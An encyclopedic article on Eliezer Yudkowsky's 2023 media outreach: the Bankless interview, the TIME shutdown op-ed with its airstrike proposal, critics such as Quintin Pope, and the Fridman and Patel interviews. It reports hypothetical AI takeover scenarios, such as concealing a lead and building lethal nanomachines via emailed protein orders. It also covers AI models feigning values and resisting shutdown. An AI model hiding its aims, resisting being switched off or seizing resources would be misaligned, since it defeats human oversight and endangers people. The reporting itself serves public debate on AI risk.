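# Eliezer Yudkowsky's turn to mass-media outreach in 2023

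## The 2022 sabbatical and the Bankless interview

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone on Earth. For most of that time he made the case online to programmers, mathematicians and philosophers. In 2023 he took it to the general public through podcasts, TIME magazine and a TED talk. The first appearance was an interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, released on 20 February 2023. He gave the interview during a sabbatical, ten months after telling his usual readers that humanity would almost certainly not survive.

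### Yudkowsky and his audience before 2023

In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It initially aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend.

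His argument involves both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence. A superintelligence outperforms any individual human, and human civilisation as a whole, at every cognitive task. The extinction risk he writes about is the chance that a superintelligence kills all or nearly all people. People in the field often give their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe as a single number, called "p(doom)".

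Yudkowsky published most of his writing on AI on LessWrong, the community blog and forum he started. His essays on reasoning drew a following there that also read his Harry Potter fan fiction. This small, unusually technical readership took him seriously. Even his opponents Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the AI safety community has no unifying argument but does have a central figure, Yudkowsky.

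MIRI's audience was narrow partly by choice, since it aimed its outreach at people who might do relevant technical work. One LessWrong commenter later wrote that the worry was that politicians might hear only that AI would be very powerful, and not that it could be very dangerous. Yudkowsky also had his own reason to distrust publicity. He had hoped that a 2015 conference on AI risk, which Elon Musk attended, would get powerful people to take notice. By his account, it led instead to OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT, and he thought this was close to the worst possible response. He had appeared on podcasts before, including Sam Harris's in 2018, but they were a sideline.

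### Why hope ran out

From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into research that it largely kept private. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers, a little at a time, so that the system's output scores better on some measure. The method works, but it produces what Yudkowsky calls "giant inscrutable matrices", and nobody can tell from them what the system is trying to do. MIRI wanted different foundations for building an AI whose thinking people could follow.

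In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory was to blame. Part of the problem was speed, since they thought AGI might arrive before the work produced results. MIRI received about $4.4 million that year from Open Philanthropy alone, so money was not the constraint. It skipped its winter fundraiser because it had no settled plan to raise money for. Its leaders did not think anyone else's plans were better.

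By late 2021 Yudkowsky was writing that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. His remaining hope was a "miracle", meaning some fact that would prove his model of the problem wrong in a favourable way. He expected little from the field, even from two of the researchers he respected most. He wrote that Paul Christiano was one of the few people with foundational ideas, but that those ideas were all wrong, and that Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, would get too little done too late.

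### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong announcing a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that survival was out of reach, so people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of survival. On a base-2 scale, doubling the odds adds one bit of dignity, whatever the starting odds. One bit raises an even chance of survival to about 67 per cent, and a chance of one in ten thousand to about two in ten thousand, which he described as going "from 0% to 0%". The second gain is negligible to someone who cares only about the final probability, but it adds as much dignity as the first. Enough such bits would in principle add up to survival, though he told readers not to count on that.

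A commenter objected that log odds are a poor measure to maximise. A gamble with equal chances of leaving survival at 0.1 or 1 per cent gives an average of 0.55 per cent, which is better than a certain 0.5 per cent, yet its average log odds are lower. Yudkowsky replied by comparing the problem to betting, where a gambler who expects many more rounds does well to stake and win fractions of a bankroll. He said log odds serve the same purpose for someone who is far behind and has many small moves left. He offered the measure as a guide to effort over the short run, not as a theory of what is valuable.

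In much of the essay, Yudkowsky warns about how people behave when they lose hope. The first danger he describes is making comforting assumptions. A person reasons that a plan can work only if some unlikely thing is true, that everyone dies if it is false, and that they may as well assume it is true. When they meet the next unpleasant fact, they make another assumption. After three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, they are planning for one world in a thousand. Yudkowsky thought that only people who had kept an accurate picture of the world would be in a position to use an unexpected opportunity.

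He was equally worried that some readers might conclude that, with everything at stake, it was acceptable to lie, steal or do worse. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. He argued that such schemes do not work in practice, and that lying destroys the trust people would need if a real chance appeared.

In the passage most relevant to 2023, Yudkowsky said that he had tried for some time to avoid alarming people, and that it had not helped. He now thought humanity came a little closer to surviving if those who expected disaster could say so openly, even at the risk that someone less stable would overhear and panic. A MIRI colleague added, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that both men had come to think success was more likely if the "larger community", meaning people already engaged with the problem, had more honest conversations. The essay does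 not propose going to the public.

The date caused confusion, which Yudkowsky had encouraged. At the end of the essay, an imagined reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then suggests that readers work out for themselves what is true. According to the colleague, only the title and that final answer were jokes. The pessimism was real, but MIRI had not given up, and a high p(doom) was not a strategy. Not all of MIRI's staff shared Yudkowsky's view. In a survey a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied had put the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

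Readers were divided over the essay. One much-discussed reply rejected the framing with an expletive and said that aiming at dignity amounted to giving up. Another reader called the essay strongly demotivating. An MIT student wrote that it had persuaded two of three friends to stay out of AI work, since an expert had told them it was hopeless. Others took the opposite lesson, and one said the essay had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, another forum member accepted the bleak odds and the log-odds goal for the sake of argument and objected only to the attitude, which they found depressing and so a poor way to reach that goal. This criticism is fair on Yudkowsky's own terms, because he had recommended a state of mind for its effects, which were bad for some readers.

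In a side argument that anticipated what came next, several commenters in the same thread said that if alignment was hopeless, the sensible course was to stop AGI from being built and to raise the alarm loudly. Others doubted that Yudkowsky was the right person to raise it. One called him "frankly terrible at PR", and another commenter replied that far fewer people would have heard of the problem without him.

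### The Bankless interview

Yudkowsky had written in April 2022 that he had burned himself out and was taking "some time partways off". He was still resting when Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, the hosts of Bankless, invited him on. They planned to start with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot released in November 2022, move on to superintelligence, and finish with what AI would mean for crypto. They never got to crypto. Hoffman said afterwards that they could not go on with the agenda "because... what was the point?" Adams recorded an introduction warning listeners not to continue unless they were ready for an existential crisis, and compared Yudkowsky to a doctor telling a patient that the illness is terminal.

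The conversation began calmly. Asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT itself, Yudkowsky said "Zero", because it was not smart enough to do serious harm. He worried about what the money pouring into the field would eventually produce.

Yudkowsky used markets to explain superintelligence to an audience of investors. An ordinary person cannot predict next week's price of Microsoft shares better than the market does, because the price already reflects whatever that person knows. Chess programs have a similar advantage in choosing moves, so a human who thinks they see a better one is almost always wrong. A superintelligence would have this advantage over all of humanity, in everything. Nobody could predict its moves, but people could predict that it would achieve its goals, just as they can predict that the chess program will win.

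In Yudkowsky's view, the outcome therefore depended on the AI's goals. He expected it to be indifferent to people rather than hateful. Its goals would not include them, and it could use their atoms for something else. He said minds that care about humans are possible in principle, but nobody knows how to build one on purpose. He did not consider morality the hard part, because engineers could not even have a powerful AI copy a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world as a side effect.

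His main evidence came from evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans over millions of generations for one thing, passing on their genes. Humans nonetheless grew up with no idea what a gene was, and with desires that had happened to lead to reproduction in their original surroundings. In new surroundings, those desires no longer reliably lead to reproduction. People use contraception, and they like ice cream better than anything their ancestors could have eaten. He argued that no law of nature guarantees that a system trained hard on a simple goal will end up wanting that goal. He expected gradient descent to do no better than evolution had, and perhaps worse.

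Sciences normally recover from mistakes like this because researchers who begin as optimists fail repeatedly and learn why the problem is hard. Yudkowsky thought that researchers would solve alignment too if they had fifty years and unlimited retries, but that the first serious failure would kill everyone. In the scenario he sketched, a laboratory's AI becomes able to design its own successor and gains a vast technological lead, which it conceals. It orders custom proteins by email, has an unwitting person mix them, and uses the result to build microscopic machines that spread through the air, until everybody on Earth "falls over dead in the same second". He presented this as the minimum to expect, since a smarter mind would improve on any plan he could think of. He was far less definite about timing. He said it might take three years or fifteen, and he did not see it taking fifty unless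 some other catastrophe intervened.

Hoffman asked what he would do with "God mode" over AI for the rest of the decade. Yudkowsky said that he would shut down all the large computing clusters, put the best scientists on an island, and have them look for a kind of AI not based on gradient descent. He doubted that ten years would be enough. When Adams asked why countries could not simply agree to be careful, he wondered how the world could ever reach a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. Near the end, he said that people who hoped for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. Five weeks later he called in TIME for a worldwide shutdown of this kind, so the interview fits poorly with the idea that a campaign was already under way.

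Yudkowsky told the hosts that he had time for podcasts because he was on "something of a sabbatical". After working on the problem for twenty years, he had concluded that everyone was going to die, and he felt burned out. He mentioned no media plan, and said that when he went back to work he might join a research group such as Redwood Research or the AI company Anthropic, or just keep writing. He was not sure that educating the public achieved much, since people who understood the danger would still not know what to do, and he thought the episode was more likely than not to do more harm than good. He called the appearance "an experiment" and said that, with everything in ruins, he might as well tell the truth and see whether a listener thought of something he had missed.

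### Reception

Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) ran for an hour and 38 minutes. The next day the hosts released their half-hour discussion of it, Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), for free, saying that "the fate of humanity might depend on it". These discussions normally went only to paying subscribers. A copy of the video's YouTube page, from Bankless (2023), shows 294,537 views, a large number for a conversation about alignment. The copy is undated, so it is unclear how many of those views came before the TIME article brought Yudkowsky wider attention.

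Listeners sent in enough questions for a second session, held live on Twitter soon afterwards. Some thought Yudkowsky was another in a long line of people predicting the end of the world, as others had over nuclear weapons. He answered that nobody can learn how a technology behaves by psychoanalysing the people who talk about it. Adams asked whether a nearly superintelligent AI could work out alignment for us. Yudkowsky replied that an AI we could trust to answer honestly would already have to be aligned.

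The most detailed criticism came from the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, whose *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) went through the episode claim by claim and put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent. His best objection was that natural selection never acted directly on what humans value, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts an AI's values and thinking. Pope argued that selection could shape only the brain's learning process and built-in rewards, and could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness because they had no such concept. An AI trained on human writing, however, will have a concept of human values for the training to work on. This account makes the human taste for ice cream much less mysterious. Humans have circuits that reward sugar and fat, and when eating ice cream activates them, people come to want more. For AI, the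 lesson is to avoid rewarding bad actions, which Pope admitted is not easy when developers do not fully know what their reward systems measure.

He also objected to picturing human minds as one tiny corner of a vast space of possible minds. He argued that nobody could soon build most conceivable minds, because the workable learning methods are few and similar, and nearly all the training data comes from people. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40 quantities. This is good evidence that similar training produces similar networks, but weaker evidence that such networks share human aims. For that claim, Pope relied on the similarity between AI training and human learning.

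Yudkowsky first responded that Pope's essay was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He was surprised that anyone would pick apart an unscripted talk for beginners when he had made the case more carefully in a written list of reasons why alignment is hard. Pope replied that he had answered an item on that list seven months earlier, in a post that drew less than a twentieth as many comments. He named a different point as his strongest, about whether current systems improve themselves. Yudkowsky said Pope had misread him and that he had meant only that a finished model does not get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope added the correction to his essay but still thought the argument was wrong. They did not discuss evolution in the short exchange.

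The evolution objection has some answers. A reader of *My Objections* asked what happens if somebody deliberately rewards an AI for bad behaviour, which Pope's remedy does not cover. In the Twitter session, Yudkowsky had already answered a listener who made part of Pope's case, that training on human data would also give an AI human values. He agreed that such an AI would probably understand a good deal about people, but he knew of no way to isolate the moral part of that understanding and make the system plan according to it. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about whether training on examples of good behaviour does this, and whether it would still work once a system is far more capable than its trainers. The evolution analogy settles neither question, and Pope showed that it does not justify Yudkowsky's near-certainty. It still counts against the view that training a system for a goal guarantees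 that the system will want it.

Several LessWrong readers resented the brush-off, while others said Yudkowsky had already debated enough critics at length. One reader pointed out that Pope was addressing the podcast's listeners, as Yudkowsky had been, and did not need a reply from him. Far more people had heard a simplified version of the argument than the careful one, so critics would naturally target the simplified version.

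The friendly response surprised MIRI, which later listed it among the developments of 2023 that persuaded it to put more effort into reaching policymakers and the public. People disagreed about the cause. One forum writer took the hosts' willingness to listen as a sign that Yudkowsky's circle had always underestimated ordinary people. A commenter replied that serious books on alignment had already tried to reach the public, and that the public had become ready for the subject only in the previous six months or so, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky also leaned towards timing as the explanation. He told Adams that AI had become powerful enough for him to say what he had long thought without people finding it incomprehensible. MIRI likewise credited ChatGPT with helping to shift the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public debate without being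 dismissed. ChatGPT was the first topic on the hosts' agenda and probably explains why a crypto show wanted an episode on AI, but it does not explain why the hosts abandoned the rest of the agenda. Adams told Yudkowsky during the recording that, after what he had said, turning to crypto felt pointless.

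## The TIME op-ed of March 2023

On 29 March 2023, five weeks after the Bankless interview, TIME published an op-ed by Yudkowsky titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down". He was responding to an open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause. He wanted governments to stop the training of powerful AI systems everywhere, by military force if necessary.

### The open letter

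The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and had been out for two weeks. The letter proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, but also looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society could enjoy the systems it already had. The institute dates the letter to 22 March, although it reached the press a week later. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories at the time, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later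 passed 31,000.

Yudkowsky did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He wrote in TIME that the pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but that they had understated the danger and asked for too little. They had written about "human-competitive" AI, while he was worried about what happens once AI is smarter than humans. In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he recalled that TIME gave him one day to write the piece, because the subject would otherwise have stopped being topical.

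### The argument

Yudkowsky began by arguing that researchers cannot calculate in advance what a new AI system will be able to do, so a laboratory could cross a critical threshold without noticing. He expected that if somebody built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would die, and he called this "the obvious thing that would happen".

Yudkowsky did not think survival was impossible in principle, but he thought it would require careful preparation and new scientific insights. Without these, he expected the kind of AI he had described on Bankless, which would be indifferent to people and could escape the computer by ordering proteins by email. He asked readers to picture an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people do, and he compared humanity's chances against such an AI to those of the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first.

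His case against a six-month pause was mainly about time. AI research had taken more than sixty years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also argued, as he had on Bankless, that researchers would get only one critical attempt. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the alignment work, and he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan at all. The thirty-year figure is based only on how long AI itself took, and nothing known about alignment supports it. But his objection to the letter does not depend on that figure, since a problem that takes five years would also outlast the pause.

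Yudkowsky turned to the public because he thought the industry could not stop itself. Many researchers privately expected a catastrophe, he wrote, but each believed the others would carry on without them, so they all stayed. He wanted outsiders to step in and solve this collective action problem.

In the most personal passage, he quoted an email from his partner, who had seen her daughter lose her first tooth and felt that everything was going too fast. He presented this grief as "the insider conversation". A LessWrong reader objected that it reflected one insider with extreme views for the field, and that the public would take it as typical. Another replied that many people building AGI did think it might kill everyone, and that the public didn't know this. The worry that the second reader described was widespread, but the near-certainty expressed in the op-ed was much rarer.

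In an aside, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can tell whether an AI is self-aware. He added that if GPT-5 was as large an advance as GPT-4 had been, people could no longer justifiably assume that GPT-5 was not self-aware. He said the danger of extinction did not depend on whether AI was conscious.

### The proposed moratorium

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemptions for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, countries would shut down large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. International agreements would keep the banned work from moving abroad. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking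 an advantage.

Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

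Whether the op-ed's proposals are reasonable depends heavily on p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction. One LessWrong commenter, who put the risk at about 1 per cent, wrote that almost everyone would find the proposals deranged at that level and would support them at 50 per cent or more. Another answered that 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million deaths, enough to justify decades of safety research. This is a good argument for research but a weaker one for airstrikes, because a nuclear war could kill far more than 80 million people. To compare the two dangers, governments would need to know how much a strike would lower the risk of extinction and how likely it was to start a nuclear war, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for either.

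### Why he wrote it

The next day Yudkowsky recorded an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked what the op-ed was for, given that governments were unlikely to adopt the plan. Yudkowsky said he, too, had thought it very unlikely and had assumed the idea had no popular support, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. He denied having any cleverer purpose, and said it seemed foolish and undignified "to not even try to say what ought to be done".

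This explains much of the change since February, when he told the Bankless hosts that people hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. But he told Patel that he still expected everyone to die, and he wrote on 31 March that he did not expect governments to adopt the policy. The new evidence was thin; he described it as "rumors" and said that nobody in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they had grasped the problem.

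Patel also asked what the world would do with the time. Yudkowsky did not think researchers would solve alignment in a few years, and he hoped instead for ways to make people more intelligent. That was why he had suggested in the op-ed an exception for AI trained only on biology and never on internet text. He had written that he would drop the exception at once if it complicated the ban.

Patel's main objection was that the call for a stop came too early. Existing systems were not dangerous, he argued, so the public might think Yudkowsky was crying wolf, and it might be better to wait until something like GPT-6. Yudkowsky replied that neither he nor the letter's signatories had said existing systems were dangerous. He said people seemed ready to listen now, and he distrusted clever attempts to time public opinion. He could not predict what GPT-5 would be able to do. He thought it would probably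 not end the world, but by then companies might have built its predecessors into everything, which would make a halt harder politically and technically.

His last reason was that a cap on computing power slows progress without stopping it, because algorithms keep improving. If the cap starts when systems are more capable, less time remains before they become dangerous. This is a good reason to act early even if nobody can predict what the next model will do. But there is still the political risk Patel had raised, that people might ignore a later warning if this one came to look premature.

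### The dispute over force

Much of the reaction concerned the sentences about airstrikes and nuclear risk. Business Insider led with "shut it all down" and his complaint about the letter. Futurism wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to stop AI "by any means necessary", words he had not used. The harshest article was Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which accused him of wanting to threaten countries with nuclear weapons if they would not stop their research.

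Vice was wrong about the threat. Yudkowsky had proposed conventional strikes, and the nuclear risk he asked allies to accept was that the other country might retaliate. The Vice headline was closer to the op-ed than the article was, since he did rank extinction by AI as worse than a full nuclear exchange. Vice also raised a serious practical objection that an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would start a war. Yudkowsky wanted both countries to join the agreement, so that only countries outside it would need to be deterred. If China stayed out, however, his policy would mean accepting the risk Vice described.

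Other critics said that he was calling for violence. According to Shapira in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate from April 2026, the investor Marc Andreessen was one of them. Yudkowsky answered on Twitter on 30 March 2023 that all law rests on force, since people who break it go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape. He wrote that he had learned from George Orwell and Robert Heinlein to admit this openly, and that he did so to help honest opponents argue that using force was not worth it. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force, since people who say they reject violence don't ordinarily mean that they want to abolish taxes or the police.

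The next day he added that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He gave the example of Russia building a large computing cluster after Britain, the United States and China came to believe that it might kill everyone. The three countries would attack the cluster even under threat of nuclear retaliation, he said, so Russia would be safer knowing this in advance than counting on them to back down.

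The argument that force would be lawful is weaker against a country that never accepted the law. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them and that striking a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". His one precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, a reader replied that this attack was itself unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. The reader thought Israel had been right to attack, but added that countries had never signed an agreement of this kind to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Osirak shows that a state might carry out such a strike, but it does not provide a legal basis for a standing policy of them.

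At TED in April, the host asked Yudkowsky whether he would justify anything to stop AI. He answered that stopping it would take states and international agreements. He said that force ultimately backs all such agreements, and called using it against non-signatories "a more extreme measure". He had not proposed that individuals use violence, and said the decisive argument against it was that it would not work. A LessWrong reader called the claim about treaties false, because countless trade, climate and disarmament agreements depend only on good relations and mutual benefit. The reader was right about treaties in general, but Yudkowsky's case depends only on the narrower claim that an AI ban would require force, since in his view a single violator could kill everyone, including people in countries that complied.

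Forum readers also argued over weapons treaties. One thought the op-ed was no more a call for violence than a ban on chemical weapons is. Another replied that states had seldom used force over breaches of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, that its legality was doubtful when they did, and that nobody had proposed risking a nuclear exchange to stop a breach. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky took the non-proliferation system as a model because the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated on it despite hating each other. It is a good precedent for cooperation between frightened rivals but a poor one for airstrikes, since North Korea acquired nuclear weapons without being bombed. Yudkowsky himself wrote that if North Korea built a secret AI data centre, he would want diplomats to demand a shutdown first, and the centre to be destroyed with conventional weapons if they failed.

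He also explained in the essay that he had mentioned airstrikes because some treaties are never enforced, and he wanted readers to know that this one would have to be. He thought critics would have called him naive if he had left enforcement out. He complained that opponents had instead invented a quotation about bombing data centres.

The dispute revived in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. John Alioto, an AI engineer, told Shapira that rhetoric like Yudkowsky's had helped create the moment. He objected that the op-ed made no exception for allies and that people work in data centres. Shapira replied that it was misleading to describe a whole policy as a call for violence just because one branch of it, which everyone hopes to avoid, ends in an airstrike. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that individual attacks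 would not work, because if one company or researcher stopped, others would buy the same chips and continue. Critics can accurately describe his plan as a threat of war between states, but it does not support attacks on companies or their staff.

### The White House briefing

On 30 March Peter Doocy, a Fox News correspondent, raised the subject at the daily White House press briefing. According to the White House transcript, he began with the open letter and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published in October 2022, and said a "comprehensive process" was under way.

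Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The transcript records laughter in the room and from Jean-Pierre, who told him his delivery was "quite something". Doocy continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She said again that there was a comprehensive process, and that the White House had seen the letter and understood the concerns.

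When Doocy asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, then remarked on how dramatically he had put it. There was more laughter, and he asked whether anything was more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying. "Thank you for the drama," she said, and moved on. The next reporter introduced a question about a journalist detained in Russia as "a little more serious".

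Asher (2023), *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means …*, focused on the laughter. Asher dated the briefing to Friday, a day late, and wrote that the White House had seen a letter from MIRI, when Jean-Pierre was talking about the open letter. Some forum readers compared the scene to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials and television hosts brush off an approaching comet. That may be too harsh, because the first laugh followed a deliberately deadpan question and could have been at Doocy's manner. Her answers are clearer evidence of how little the op-ed had influenced the administration. She used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times and did not address Yudkowsky's proposal. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* adds that the National Security Council had not commented more than 24 hours after the network asked.

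### The April 2023 experiment

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of extinction risk, tested the op-ed on American adults. In April 2023 it recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and assigned about 50 to each of seven media items. Before and after reading or watching their item, participants named three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated the probability of extinction and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

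The other items were a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a CNBC interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus, an Economist piece, a second TIME article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, and an article and a video from Fox News. The video has the same title as Fox News' report on the briefing. The clip in that report shows Doocy's exchange with Jean-Pierre, so the video's viewers heard Yudkowsky's claim as the audience laughed.

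| Item | Participants with higher awareness | Rise in mean extinction probability (points) | Rise in mean concern (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, TIME | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Russell, CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Marcus, CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Barten and Yampolskiy, TIME | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
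| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The op-ed raised the average probability estimate the most, but on the other measures it did about as well as the milder interviews and the Economist piece. Each item had 50 participants, so the gap between 48 and 52 per cent is two people. The briefing clip raised the average probability estimate by about 8 points and raised concern less than any other item did. This may be because the laughter blunted the message or because fewer participants trusted Fox News than the other outlets, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

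The Existential Risk Observatory also asked about the six-month pause. Across the items, the share of participants who wanted laboratories to pause rose from 24 to 39 per cent, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if they did not rose from 22 to 35 per cent. Support for a pause by the laboratories was highest among people who had watched Marcus or Russell, at 54 per cent afterwards. Participants also rated how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause. Their ratings rose by 1.5 points out of 10 for both the op-ed and the CNN interview, by 1.2 for CNBC, and by 0.3 or less for the two Fox items. The scale measured whether people would vote at all, so a higher score does not necessarily indicate support for the pause. The Observatory did not ask about Yudkowsky's proposal of an indefinite ban with military enforcement.

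The survey had no control group, so some participants may have changed their answers because they guessed what it was about. The Observatory measured only immediate effects and did not weight its sample to match the population. One commenter noted that Prolific's users tend to be liberal and well educated, and that 74 per cent had voted for Biden over Trump. The Observatory replied that samples of this size were large enough to detect big changes. That is a fair defence of the finding that awareness rose overall, but not of the ranking of one item above another.

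## The long interviews and the TED talk

Apart from the Bankless episode, Yudkowsky's best-known long interviews of 2023 and his TED talk all reached the public after the TIME op-ed of 29 March. The podcaster Lex Fridman released his interview on 30 March, according to Glasp's summary page for the video, *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), so they must have recorded it before the op-ed appeared or within a day of it. Dwarkesh Patel recorded his interview on 30 March and released it on 6 April. Logan Bartlett's interview came out on 6 May. Yudkowsky spoke at TED2023, held in Vancouver from 17 to 21 April, but TED did not officially release the video until July.

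Fridman's interest predated the op-ed, since he had tweeted around the time of the Bankless episode that he would love to talk to Yudkowsky. The op-ed may have contributed to TED's invitation, which came about two weeks later.

### Lex Fridman and the mind in a box

Fridman's interview lasts three hours and 23 minutes, and he has a very large general audience. Glasp's page for the interview shows 1.8 million views, about six times the number on the copy of the Bankless video's page. *The Idiot* (2025), a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, calls Fridman "one of the world's most popular interviewers". The outline in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists 52 minutes on how AGI might kill people and shorter stretches on consciousness, aliens, ego and love.

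One thought experiment best shows how the argument fared. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being a human mind in a box, built by aliens much slower and less intelligent than he was, and consider how he would change their world. People find it hard to picture something far more intelligent than themselves, so the thought experiment gave Fridman the role of the more intelligent mind. But Fridman kept drifting to other subjects, and Yudkowsky kept bringing him back. In the LessWrong thread *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, one listener called the exchange "pretty painful". Another wrote that when they got frustrated with people for missing a point, they were often just boring those people.

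A newcomer to the forum liked the thought experiment as a picture of superior intelligence but thought it assumed too much. Making the builders aliens guaranteed that the mind in the box would be foreign to them, the newcomer argued, whereas real AI learns from human writing. The newcomer suggested imagining a sped-up John von Neumann, the mathematician, in a box in a human world, and thought that even an army of von Neumanns who objected to factory farming would probably not kill everyone. The newcomer also argued that different methods for finding the highest point of a function tend to find the same point, so gradient descent might produce minds much like those that evolution produced.

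Another reader answered that such methods find only a nearby peak, and that a function can have many, so two minds could predict text equally well and still be very different. This defeats the mathematical argument but does not show that an AI's mind will be alien. The thought experiment shows only that a much faster mind could get its way if it wanted to. To explain why it would want to, Yudkowsky needed the further premise that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the mind has more resources and is not switched off. Several listeners thought he had not explained this well enough for Fridman's audience.

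Yudkowsky had similar doubts. In his closing words, which a listener quoted in *Why Eliezer should agree to a follow up interview with Lex*, he said, "I do worry I didn't address a whole lot of fundamental questions".

### Dwarkesh Patel and the actor

The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky — Why AI will kill us* (2023) runs four hours and three minutes. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, used terms such as "stochastic gradient descent" without explaining them, so he seems to have expected listeners to know some machine learning. He spent much of the time proposing reasons AI might not kill everyone.

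One of them was that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human text and so might start with something like human psychology. Patel reasoned that a model has to simulate the thoughts and emotions behind a piece of writing in order to reproduce it. Yudkowsky answered that an actor who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer does not become Buffy. Patel compared the model to a child instead, saying that a child whose parents tell him to be nice will probably become nice rather than pretend for twenty years. Yudkowsky replied that his own parents had tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, and that he had learned to give the right answers without believing them. When Patel said that most people keep the religion they grow up with, Yudkowsky said that surviving religions are the ones that few people leave, and that many more people would leave a religion introduced by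 aliens.

Patel then argued that training tends to favour simpler systems, and that a system pretending to be a person is more complicated than one that simply is that person, because it must contain both the pretender and the role. Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribed what the model learns to do. It has to continue text by anyone on the internet and change character as soon as it can tell who is speaking, and no human mind is built for that. To predict a clever person well, he added, it would also need that person's ability to make plans and reflect on its own thinking. He admitted that this was "not airtight logic", but he did not trust a model that had this ability to keep all of it devoted to the performance.

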